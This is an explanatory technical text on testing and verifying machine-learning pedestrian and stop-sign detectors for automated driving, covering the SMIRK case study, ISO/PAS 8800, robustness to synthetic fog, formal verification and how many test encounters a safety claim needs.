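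Augmentation cannot add new signs or new people. If York's 1,200 images of stop signs show only 30 different signs, ten altered copies of each image give 12,000 more images of the same 30 signs. Augmentation also cannot correct a developer's wrong idea of how heavy rain looks through the car's camera. Hawkins expects the log to record the improvements in performance during training, and developers can attribute an improvement to a particular technique only by training with and without it. When developers combine techniques for the first time, Paterson and colleagues also ask for evidence that the combination still works.

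Images without pedestrians teach the detector what to ignore. They made up 1.98% of SMIRK's development data, and only 0.23% of the data showed a cylinder, the only decoy available for training. Borg and colleagues found the cylinder images essential for teaching the detector to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes.

### Setting the confidence threshold

SMIRK's team chose the confidence threshold using the 27,843 tuning images. The requirement allows false positives in at most 0.1% of images, or 27 of these images, and a threshold of 0.448 gave that rate. This is the limit itself, although Borg and colleagues describe it as meeting the requirement with a safety margin.

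The threshold did not keep false positives within the limit on new objects. On the internal test data, the detector produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images within 80 m, or 0.42%, four times the limit. Most came from cones and spheres. If cylinders were as common in the tuning images as in the rest of the development data, the team had set the threshold using about 64 decoy images, all of cylinders.

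The team kept the threshold and relied on the anomaly detector to reject the shapes. This reduced the false positives to 13, all of them real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes, but added 20 missed pedestrians within 50 m. Raising the threshold could also have removed cones, but it too risked missing pedestrians.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a team tests a detector on 10,000 images with a pedestrian and 10,000 without:

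| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.45 | 300 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 900 | 2 |

Half of these images show a pedestrian. On them, lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.20 makes the model detect 200 more pedestrians and produce 50 more false detections. The trade-off is less favorable on a real drive, where most frames show no pedestrian. If the car records one frame with a pedestrian for every 100 without, the model detects a pedestrian in only two more frames for the same 50 false detections.

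Whether a low detection threshold is worthwhile depends on the rest of the vehicle. It does little harm if tracking software discards isolated false detections, but it could cause rear-end collisions if a single detection can trigger full braking. Machine-learning engineers can't settle this from the detector's scores, so the people responsible for the braking function need to help choose the threshold.

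### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. This problem affects any choice between trained models. A network with 7.5 million weights can fit the same images in many ways, and the random seed helps determine which one training finds.

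SMIRK's results show how an average could hide such a difference. On the internal test data, the detector missed 191 pedestrians, 169 of whom were at the edge of the image, entering or leaving the camera's view. Another version could miss twice as many pedestrians at the edge and still have an overall recall of 99.73%, compared with 99.86% for this one.

The newer evidence from driving is limited. *MOVER* (2026) reports one nuScenes result per design, with no measure of the variation between seeds, and so warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few millimetres between separately trained models. In *CLOVER* (2026), three versions of a route-planning model, trained with different seeds, differed by less than 0.02 points on the NAVSIM benchmark. This small difference is reassuring about the benchmark score, but underspecified models can also have similar average scores, so the three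 might still perform differently in unusual situations.

Studies that look beyond average performance find more disagreement between versions of a model. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) compares variants of the detector YOLOv3, made by randomly disabling parts of the network while keeping its overall performance almost the same. The variants disagreed on 30% to 50% of the boxes around people in COCO photographs. Retraining the network would have been a more direct test but took too long. *Losing the name before the box* did include retraining. Among its five seeds, a team choosing the version with the highest mAP would have picked the one with the lowest coverage of unfamiliar objects, though the gap in coverage was only 2.25 points.

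A team can train each design with several seeds and compare the versions on hard subsets of the internal test data, such as people at the edge of the image. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) defines the resilience rate as a model's average score over three severities of a disturbance, divided by its score on clean images. A detector that scores 0.60 on clean images and averages 0.48 in fog has a resilience rate of 0.80. One that scores 0.50 and 0.45 has a higher rate, 0.90, but performs worse in fog, so the team should choose by the fog scores.

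### Choosing from the Pareto front

York trains many candidates and keeps those that meet its requirements. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting these by missed signs and false detections and choosing one from the Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The four invented candidates below all meet York's limits of 5% and 1%.

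| Candidate | Frames with a missed sign | Sign-free frames with a false detection | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 0.8% | Yes |
| B | 3.0% | 0.4% | Yes |
| C | 3.5% | 0.6% | No, B is better on both |
| D | 4.5% | 0.1% | Yes |

The front rules out C but leaves A, B and D. Choosing B over A means accepting one more miss per 100 frames with a sign to avoid four false detections per 1,000 frames without one. York leaves this choice to a judgement about how each kind of error affects the car, with the reasons recorded in the log. Hawkins describes plotting the candidates' mAP instead, but this doesn't work because mAP combines the two kinds of error into one number.

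Each candidate's place on the plot also depends on its threshold, and a small adjustment might put B ahead of D. For a fair comparison, the team can set every candidate's threshold to give the same rate of false detections, then compare the misses.

SMIRK's team selected the version to release using only average precision at an IoU of 0.5. YOLOv5's default score gives that measure a weight of 10% and gives the other 90% to the average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. Suppose one version scores 0.95 on the first measure and 0.60 on the second, and another scores 0.92 and 0.65. The second version has the higher default score (0.677 against 0.635), but SMIRK's rule would select the first. Finding the pedestrian matters more for emergency braking than fitting the box exactly, so the change makes sense. Borg and colleagues considered adding measures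 of fairness across attributes such as gender and size, but decided that a simple score would be easier to interpret.

### Why the best score is too high

A test score depends partly on luck with the test images, so choosing the candidate with the highest score favours lucky ones. Suppose York trains 20 candidates that all have a true mAP of 0.89, just below the required 0.90. If luck shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, each candidate has a 16% chance of reaching 0.90. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%. The highest score would be about 0.909 on average, but the selected candidate would average only 0.89 on new images.

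All the candidates are tested on the same images, so the chance errors in their scores are partly shared and the bias is smaller in practice. But teams may try far more than 20 versions, and if they keep the best epoch of each training run, every epoch counts as another candidate.

Some of the variation in scores between versions reflects real differences in performance. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), five training runs of a detector on Cityscapes gave an average mAP of 51.46 with a standard deviation of 0.82. With that spread, the best of five should score about one point above the average, and part of that advantage may hold on new data. Combining the outputs of all five raised mAP to 54.29, which is 2.83 points above the average, but it requires more computing time. SMIRK's detector typically takes 22 ms per image, so five copies running one after another would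 take 110 ms and exceed the system's 100 ms limit.

How much of the best seed's advantage carries over to new data depends on the dataset. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares the proven local robustness of networks trained with different random seeds on two test sets. For handwritten digits, the correlation between the two sets was at least 96.6%, so the best seeds on the first set were also the best on the second. For the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was weak, and a seed chosen on the first set could be mediocre on the second.

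Comparisons between designs need the same caution. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), on medical imaging, argues that because results vary between random seeds, more evidence should be needed to call one model better than another.

The main safety reason for logging rejected attempts is that an assessor can't otherwise tell how many candidates a team tried. An mAP of 0.909 is much stronger evidence if it comes from a team's only candidate than if it is the best of 20.

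### Confidence in frameworks and tools

Developers rely on software they did not write, including the training framework, the data loader and the program that calculates the scores. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus of safety work from implementation towards data and tools. The standard has a separate clause on confidence in development frameworks and tools. Validas, a company that qualifies software tools, adds in its guide *ISO/PAS 8800* that the tool rules in ISO 26262 also apply. Under those rules, engineers ask whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to notice the fault.

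Developers may well not notice bugs in machine-learning software. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes silent bugs, which produce wrong outputs or wrong training adjustments without a crash or an error message. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that checks a model before training and tests it on two collections of real bugs. No such check could catch 21 of 27 silent bugs, because they were in the code surrounding the model. One program shuffled the images and their labels separately, so the labels no longer matched. Another calculated accuracy incorrectly. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) finds that earlier research has largely overlooked compilers, the programs that convert a model into faster code.

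A bug in the scoring program is more dangerous than one in the training code. A training bug usually produces a worse model, and testing has a fair chance of exposing it, but a scoring bug can make a bad model look good in every later test that uses the same program. Teams should therefore check the scoring program first. They can give it the correct labels as a detector's output, which should produce a perfect score, and then shuffle the labels, which should lower the score sharply. They can also run it on a case small enough to work out by hand, such as the five stop-sign images with an average precision of 0.69. Independent testers are better protected from scoring bugs if they write their own program instead of using the developers'.

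ISO states in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 that the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves contain AI. York's generator of synthetic rain and glare is one such tool, so York has to make its own case for trusting the images.

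## Testing the selected model on independent data

Once developers have chosen a model, people who did not build it test it. In the SMIRK project, the company Semcon led development with support from RISE, and engineers from another partner, Infotiv, led the testing. The testers were independent of the developers, but their test images came from the same simulator and scripts as the training data.

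A sound verification procedure has five steps:

1. Developers freeze the component. They archive the weights together with the confidence threshold, the image pre-processing and any later checks, because a change to any of these can change the results.
2. Testers fix the pass/fail criteria before they see any results. They write down each limit, the formula behind it and the slices (subsets of the data, such as children or night scenes) that they will score separately.
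3. Developers hand over the frozen component, and the testers keep the verification data to themselves.
4. Testers run the data through the component and score the outputs.
5. Testers report each failure with its conditions, such as distance, lighting, clothing and the number of consecutive frames.

Developers should be told the conditions in which the model fails but should not receive the test images. For example, it is enough for them to know that the model misses one in five pedestrians at the edge of the image. If they then retrain the model, the next round of testing needs new verification data.

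### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of test cases

ISO/PAS 8800 requires evidence that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements, and confidence that it has no unintended functions. According to Hawkins, test cases for a component must:

- verify its safety requirements adequately within the specified input space;
- each include pass/fail criteria;
- come from a suitable combination of the methods in ISO 26262, which are analysis of the requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing.

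An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the software should treat alike, such as all pedestrians between 25 and 50 m away. Boundary values are the extremes of a range, and error guessing means choosing tests from experience of what tends to go wrong. York's verification data include images chosen by boundary values and by error guessing.

These methods come from ordinary software testing. For a neural network, each class needs many images and the pass/fail criterion has to be a rate. A test case for a detector is in effect a slice of the dataset with a limit on that rate. A team that sets limits only for the whole dataset has very few test cases, however many images it uses.

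### SMIRK's results against its requirements

SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images, 97% of which contain a pedestrian. The testers scored the pedestrian detector alone and then with the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False negatives within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
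| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21%, fails | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3%, fails |
| Position error within 80 m | at most 50 cm | largest 12.8 cm | not given separately |

The team concluded that the component met every requirement, though it met the one for false positives only with the anomaly detector. The pedestrian detector alone produced 330 false positives within 80 m. Roughly half were pyramids, and half were children whose bounding boxes fit badly. The anomaly detector rejected all the pyramids and cubes. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children, and braking for them would have been right.

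For the five-frame requirement, the team compared the measured 2.3% with a limit of 3% and recorded a pass. The specification sets the limit at 1%, so the complete component failed. The team gives no reason for the different limit, which may be a mistake. An assessor can catch this by checking every limit in the results against the original requirement.

The first row shows why testers also need to settle the formula for the score. SMIRK's team divided correct detections by all images, including more than 5,500 without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. Of the images with a pedestrian, the detector was correct on over 99%, and about 98% remained after the anomaly detector's rejections.

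The largest position error, 12.8 cm, looks too small for a single camera, whose distance estimates can easily be metres out at long range. The figure probably covers sideways position only.

### SMIRK's results by slice

The testers also scored eight slices. The percentages below are misses as a share of misses plus correct detections.

| Slice | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
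|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Near (under 50 m) | 92,028 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Far (50 to 80 m) | 65,330 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Running | 58,267 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 149,617 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Occluded | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male | 69,292 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Female | 69,291 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 69,301 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

All these rows except the near and far slices include pedestrians more than 80 m away, where the requirements do not apply. That explains most of the result for children. The complete component missed the child in 4,329 images, and in 4,035 of them the child was more than 80 m away and covered very few pixels. Within 50 m, it missed the child in under 1% of images. The team recorded the long-range weakness in its log of erroneous behaviour and showed that results for the child, scored separately, still met the limits for detection, misses and false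 positives.

The "occluded" slice covers only pedestrians whose box touches the edge of the image because they are entering or leaving the camera's view. Nobody in the simulator stands behind a parked car, so the slice does not test what most drivers would call a hidden pedestrian. The detector alone missed 165 people in this slice and 165 in the near slice, almost certainly in the same images. The team also logged this weakness and classed it as expected.

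The male and female slices each contain only one computer model of a person, a construction worker and a woman in business clothes respectively. A difference in results between the slices is therefore very weak evidence of a difference between men and women in general.

### The construction worker

The anomaly detector raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. On the internal test data, it had added only 20.

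Of the 2,762 correct detections it discarded, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. Nearly all the misses of the worker were within 50 m, where he appears in roughly 29,000 images, so the complete component missed him in about 9% of them. The overall miss rate of 3.2% meets the 7% limit only because it averages his rate with those of the other two pedestrians. Under SMIRK's requirements, the component must also identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. If the 7% limit applies to each pedestrian separately, the component failed to meet it for the worker.

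The team discusses occlusion and children in its log but doesn't mention this man. His clothing is the likely cause, because the anomaly detector was trained on three figures in casual and business clothes and is designed to reject anything that looks different from them.

Many of the rejections must have come close together, because isolated misses would not have broken the five-frame limit. SMIRK also never reverses a rejection, so one wrong rejection could stop the car from braking for the worker at all. SMIRK did brake in all four simulated driving scenarios that included him, but four drives are too few to rule out the problem.

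A table crossing each pedestrian figure with each distance range would have exposed the gap immediately. SMIRK's main slices vary one attribute at a time, and the team made a breakdown by distance only for children, whom it had already identified as a problem.

### Age and skin tone on real streets

Real street images show much larger gaps. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled pedestrians by age and gender in 8,311 images from four driving datasets, then tested eight publicly available detectors on the images. The skin-tone labels came from one of the datasets, BDD100K. The table gives the average share of pedestrians missed.

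| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The clearest result is the gap in miss rates between children and adults, which was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The overall miss rates are weak evidence about a current production car, since the detectors vary enormously and some are old. But a better detector doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap. Faster R-CNN missed only 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children, a gap of 21 percentage points. CSP, a much weaker detector, missed 37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children, a gap of 13 points. The figures for children are based on 591 labelled examples, about 70 of them at night.

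Children also have smaller bounding boxes, and Li and colleagues think this may explain the gap. Comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels would test that explanation. A safety requirement should instead compare them at equal distances in metres, because a car needs the same distance to stop for a child as for an adult. The results would then include detection failures caused by children's smaller size.

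*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found consistently poorer detection of people with darker skin. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* reported a skin-tone gap of just over 7.5%, based on an earlier version of the study by Li and colleagues. In the study's current version, however, the average difference is 0.44 points and not significant, and three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often. These results don't support a general claim in either direction, so each team has to measure the gap for its own model and camera.

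People in different groups may also appear in different places, at different distances and in different light, but a simulator can hold the scene fixed and change only the person. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses the CARLA driving simulator and real photographs to study how gender, skin tone and body size affect a transformer detector.

### Pose, clothing and light

Pose affects how often detectors miss pedestrians, even among people of similar size. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* evaluates eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a joint in the lower body, such as a knee, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart. It was also higher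 for people seen from the side, as pedestrians crossing the road usually are, than for people seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or from behind (by 6.3). All the differences in pose kept the same direction when the researchers left out people less than 110 pixels tall.

Clothing and lighting also affect how well complete cars avoid pedestrians. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023-model cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing a road at night. They varied its clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

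Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down when the mannequin wore reflective strips, which were placed to show the movement of a human body and make a pedestrian easier to see. The Mazda cut its speed by 68% for a mannequin in black when its high beams were on, but by only 30% with low beams and no street lighting.

A track test of a whole car can't show whether the camera, the detector or the braking logic was at fault. Kidd and Spivey suggest that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms handle variations in appearance poorly at night. Testers of a perception model should therefore include reflective and work clothing as slices, especially at night, because clothes that help human drivers may not help a detector.

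### Increasing the fog until the model fails

Slices describe performance in conditions that the data happen to contain. Robustness testing instead increases one disturbance step by step until the model no longer meets its requirement. York does this for fog with a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which replaces each pixel value x with

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here C is the colour of the haze and ε is its level. The image is unchanged at ε = 0 and is a solid block of colour at ε = 1. For each image, the program starts at ε = 0.5, then tries a higher level if the model's answer is correct and a lower one if it is not. It keeps halving the interval until it finds the point of failure to within 0.002. Combining the results for all images gives a curve of performance against haze. Contrast and blur have their own formulas and curves.

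In York's curve, mAP stays at or above the required 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, then falls below it. The curve is only an illustration, but Hawkins reproduces it as the result for the selected detector, "Model 3b". The DeepCert experiments include a model 3B, but it classifies small cropped pictures of speed-limit signs and draws no bounding boxes, so it could not have produced an mAP curve for a stop-sign detector.

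Even a measured limit of 0.5 would be hard to use, because the formula contains no distance. In real fog, the light reaching the camera from an object falls exponentially with distance d. If visibility V is the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5%, a common definition, then the equivalent haze level is

ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

Setting ε to 0.5 gives V = 4.3d. For a sign 80 m away, a level of 0.5 therefore means a visibility of about 350 m, which is fairly light fog. The next table applies the formula to thicker fog. Its last column uses the same half-second delay and comfortable braking at 3.5 m/s² as before.

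| Visibility | Haze level for a sign at 80 m | Distance at which the level reaches 0.5 | Highest speed for a comfortable stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 m | 0.50 | 81 m | 80 km/h |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m | 59 km/h |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m | 40 km/h |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 12 m | 27 km/h |

If York's curve were real, the detector in a car driving through fog with 100 m visibility would meet its required performance only for signs within 23 m, so the car would have to slow to about 40 km/h. Engineers could then write that speed limit into the operational design domain (ODD) instead of an abstract haze level. The car would also need a way to measure visibility while driving.

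York's aim is for the detector to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The curve can't show whether it meets this aim either, because it includes no human results. The team could show drivers the same foggy images, for the same short time, and plot the drivers' detection rate beside the model's.

Robustness curves can also change which model a team should release. In the DeepCert experiments, model 3A was more accurate than 3B on clear images (98.8% against 98.4%), but 3B did better at haze levels above about 0.7 and when contrast changed. One class of sign seemed almost unaffected by haze because both models assigned a completely blank image to that class. Testers should therefore include fogged images with no sign in them, or they may mistake a default answer for robustness.

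### Synthetic fog and real fog

York uses altered images for verification when it cannot obtain real ones, and it reports no test in real fog. The haze formula is a crude substitute because it fades every pixel equally. In real fog, a nearby kerb stays clear while a distant sign almost disappears. Testers can improve the images by measuring the distance to each point in the scene and calculating each pixel's haze from it. Even then, the images lack the glow around headlights and the water on the lens.

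Fog may not be the hardest condition. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, detectors located pedestrians less accurately in real images taken in rain and at night than in those taken in fog. DeepCert's three disturbances are haze, contrast and blur, so a model could do well on all of them without being tested in rain or darkness.

To check directly whether synthetic fog is realistic, testers need a modest set of real approaches to signs in fog, with an instrument recording the visibility. They add synthetic fog of the same visibility to clear images of the same signs and compare the miss rates. Suppose the detector misses 4% of signs in synthetic fog at 200 m visibility and 9% in real fog. The synthetic curve then understates the miss rate. The testers can't correct it by doubling its miss rates, because the difference may grow as the fog thickens. They would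 need real images at several visibilities, particularly near the limit of the ODD.

Synthetic images remain useful when they reveal failures. If a detector misses a clearly visible sign in mild synthetic haze, developers have a failure to investigate, even if the haze is not perfectly realistic. Detecting the sign is weaker evidence that the detector works, because real fog may be harder.

### What formal verification proves

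A robustness test checks individual levels of haze. A model that classifies an image correctly at 0.5 might still fail at 0.3, and a search that goes straight to higher levels would miss that failure. Formal verification covers every level in a range at once.

DeepCert does this with Marabou, a program for analysing neural networks. It translates the network into equations and inequalities, adds the haze formula with ε between 0 and a limit p, and searches for a solution in which some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. Any solution is a counterexample, a specific level of haze at which the model can fail. If no solution exists, the program has proved that haze up to p cannot change the model's answer for that image.

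DeepCert's proofs cover disturbances that occur on the road, such as haze, whereas most robustness proofs let every pixel change independently by a tiny amount. For one speed-limit sign in the DeepCert experiments, two networks had the same limit of 0.002 on pixel changes, yet one tolerated haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another sign, the network with the lower pixel limit tolerated more haze. A team choosing between networks by their pixel limits could therefore pick the one that is worse in haze.

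Each proof applies to one image and one formula. It does not cover other signs, rain, or fog that behaves differently from the formula. It also assumes that the equations match the software in the car, which may round numbers differently. DeepCert's proofs concern the class of a sign that already fills the picture, while a road detector must also find the sign and draw a box around it. York would check for missed detections with a different method, which covers only small changes to the image.

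Size is still the main obstacle to such proofs. Paterson and colleagues ran their traffic-sign proofs on only 30 images and the two simplest of their six networks, which were 82% and 85% accurate on clear images. They tested the two convolutional networks, which were over 98% accurate, but proved nothing about them. Each input image had 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. An image from SMIRK's camera has about 1.1 million numbers, and SMIRK's detector has 7.5 million weights.

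For all 30 images, the formal search found the same failure level as ordinary testing, which takes less computation. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary testing, at least for small networks and smooth disturbances like haze. A team with a full-size detector can use the same search without the proofs. Also testing at closely spaced levels from zero upwards reduces the risk of missing a failure at a lower level.

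## How much a test result proves

Suppose testers drive York's frozen detector past 59 stop signs and it detects all of them. It could still miss other signs on the road, so the testers need to know how high its miss rate could plausibly be, given this result.

If the detector misses each sign with probability p, independently of the others, it passes n signs without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want n large enough that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

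n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the detector misses no signs, showing with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most p takes about 3/p signs when p is small. Showing recall of at least 95% takes 59 signs, and showing at most one miss in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the detector misses k signs, the testers need the smallest number of signs n for which the binomial probabilities of 0 to k misses, at miss rate p, add up to no more than 5%.

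| Claim at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Three misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| At most one miss in 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,500 | 12,600 | 15,500 |
| At most one miss in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 77,500 |

The smallest test is rarely the best one, because it can fail a good detector. If the limit is 5% missed signs, a detector that misses only 1% still has a 45% chance of failing a test that uses 59 signs and allows no misses. Its chance of failing drops to 7% if the test uses 153 signs and allows three misses.

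Testers have to choose the test size and the number of permitted misses in advance. Suppose they plan to test 59 signs and permit no misses. If they would respond to a single miss by extending the test to 93 signs and permitting that one miss, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The chance that a detector meets its target can be well below 95% even after it passes a test at 95% confidence. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which only 20% of the systems tested meet the target, and half of those pass, which is 10% of all systems. The other 80% fall slightly short, and 5% of those pass, which is another 4% of all systems. If every system that passes is released, 4 in every 14 released systems, or nearly 30%, miss the target.

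### Forty thousand frames are not forty thousand tests

A detector's misses within an approach tend to come in runs, so frames from the same approach are not independent. If the detector missed nothing in 1,000 approaches of 40 frames each, testers who mistakenly counted all 40,000 frames as independent would claim a miss rate below one in 13,000.

Let r be the correlation between the results of two frames from the same approach. For n independent frames, the variance of the measured miss rate is p(1 − p)/n. With m frames per approach, each frame also shares variance with m − 1 others, which multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)r. The effective sample size is therefore

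n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 40,000 frames, m = 40 and r = 0.9, the effective sample size is 40,000/36.1, or about 1,100. The test, which had no misses, therefore supports a miss rate below one in 370. A test without misses cannot be used to estimate r, so the simplest safe choice is to count each approach once.

Berk and colleagues identify two causes of this dependence. Low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object disrupts a sensor for a few seconds and causes a run of errors. Weather lasts for minutes or hours and changes the error rate. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume that little correlation remains once a car has driven 10 m. That may be reasonable for the scene as a whole, but errors on a single object can stay correlated over that distance, since a branch that covers a sign at 60 m still covers it at 50 m.

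Approaches can be correlated too. If the 1,000 approaches come from 50 drives of 20 signs each, and results within a drive have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/2.9, or about 345.

SMIRK's 208,884 verification images show only three human figures, so the sample size is three for the claim that the component detects people whatever they wear. Even if it had detected all three perfectly, the formula would rule out only failure rates above 63%.

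### Slices and second attempts

Each slice with its own limit needs its own sample. York's six conditions have 1,728 combinations, so testing 59 signs in each would take about 102,000 approaches. Covering every pair of conditions would take about 20 combinations, or about 1,180 approaches. Published slices can be small. Li and colleagues had roughly 70 children at night, so a detector's measured miss rate of 63% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

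Testers need to correct for the number of slices only for some claims. If the detector has to pass in all 20 slices, no correction is necessary, because a slice that should fail has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the team tests 20 kinds of weather and puts whichever ones pass into the ODD, it has 20 chances to accept one that should have failed. Dividing the 5% among the 20 slices corrects for this, but raises the sample from 59 to 117 signs per slice.

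Requiring a detector to pass on every slice leads the team to reject good detectors. A detector that misses one sign in 1,000 in every slice has only a 31% chance of getting through 20 slices of 59 signs each without a miss. To avoid this, the team needs larger slices with a few misses permitted in each.

Repeated attempts inflate a test result, much as picking the best of many candidates does. Suppose a team submits ten versions, each with a true miss rate of exactly 5%. Even if each version is tested on 59 fresh signs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same 59 signs is worse, because developers can tune the model to them and the formula no longer applies.

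One remedy is to divide the 5% among the attempts in advance, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and 0.625% for the third. Passing on those attempts then requires 72, 86 and 99 fresh signs respectively, without a miss. The assessor needs to see the failed attempts as well as the final pass.

### From a hard test to the road

Because testers deliberately include many hard cases, they have to weight each condition's miss rate by its share of real encounters. An invented example shows how uncertain the result can be:

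| Condition | Share on the road | Signs tested | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 95% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Rain | 4% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Fog at night | 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The raw miss rate is 121/3,000, or 4.0%. The reweighted rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% + 0.01 × 10%, or 0.275%, about 15 times lower.

That lower figure could easily be an underestimate. If fog at night makes up 3% of encounters and clear days 93%, the estimate rises to 0.47%. The clear-day result is also uncertain, because one miss in 1,000 is compatible with a true miss rate of 0.47%, which by itself would bring the total to 0.63%. A test full of hard cases is good at finding weaknesses, but estimating the overall rate also takes many easy encounters.

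Reweighting assumes that the test signs in each condition resemble those on the road, and it can't provide a miss rate for a condition with no test data. According to Salako and Muhammad's summary, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that scenario tests need firmer rules for deciding when to stop, estimating the remaining risk and judging how far to trust a simulator.

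### When direct testing takes too long

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much data it would take to show directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers. Germany had about one traffic death per 250 million km driven in 2019. For a target ten times safer than that, and under favourable assumptions, they calculated that the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost over €1 trillion, or a third of Germany's annual economic output.

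Actual mileage falls far short. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. Even 20 million miles (32 million km) without a death would rule out only rates above one death per 11 million km, about 23 times the German rate. Teams therefore combine the test with other information, and each method adds assumptions.

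### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate of the miss rate starts with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW justified its first Level 3 system, uses a prior in which every miss rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After f misses in n encounters, the average of the updated distribution is (f + 1)/(n + 2), so 1,000 encounters without a miss give an estimated miss rate of about 0.1%.

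This prior saves only one encounter, since 95% confidence in a recall of 95% takes 58 encounters instead of 59. A larger saving has to come from knowledge the team already has, such as experience with similar detectors.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only part of a prior. Suppose that before the test she has confidence a that the miss rate is at most e, a demanding engineering target, and she wants 95% confidence that it is at most a looser limit b. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits her statement. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a formula which, after n encounters without a failure, reduces to

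confidence = a(1 − e)ⁿ / [a(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If b is one in 10,000 and e is one in 100,000, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 8,300 clean encounters instead of the 30,000 the ordinary formula requires. One who starts with 50% needs more than the formula requires, about 32,700. The saving depends almost entirely on the 90%, so the assessor has to justify that figure with evidence other than the test itself. If she has already counted the verification results in the 90%, she can't count them again.

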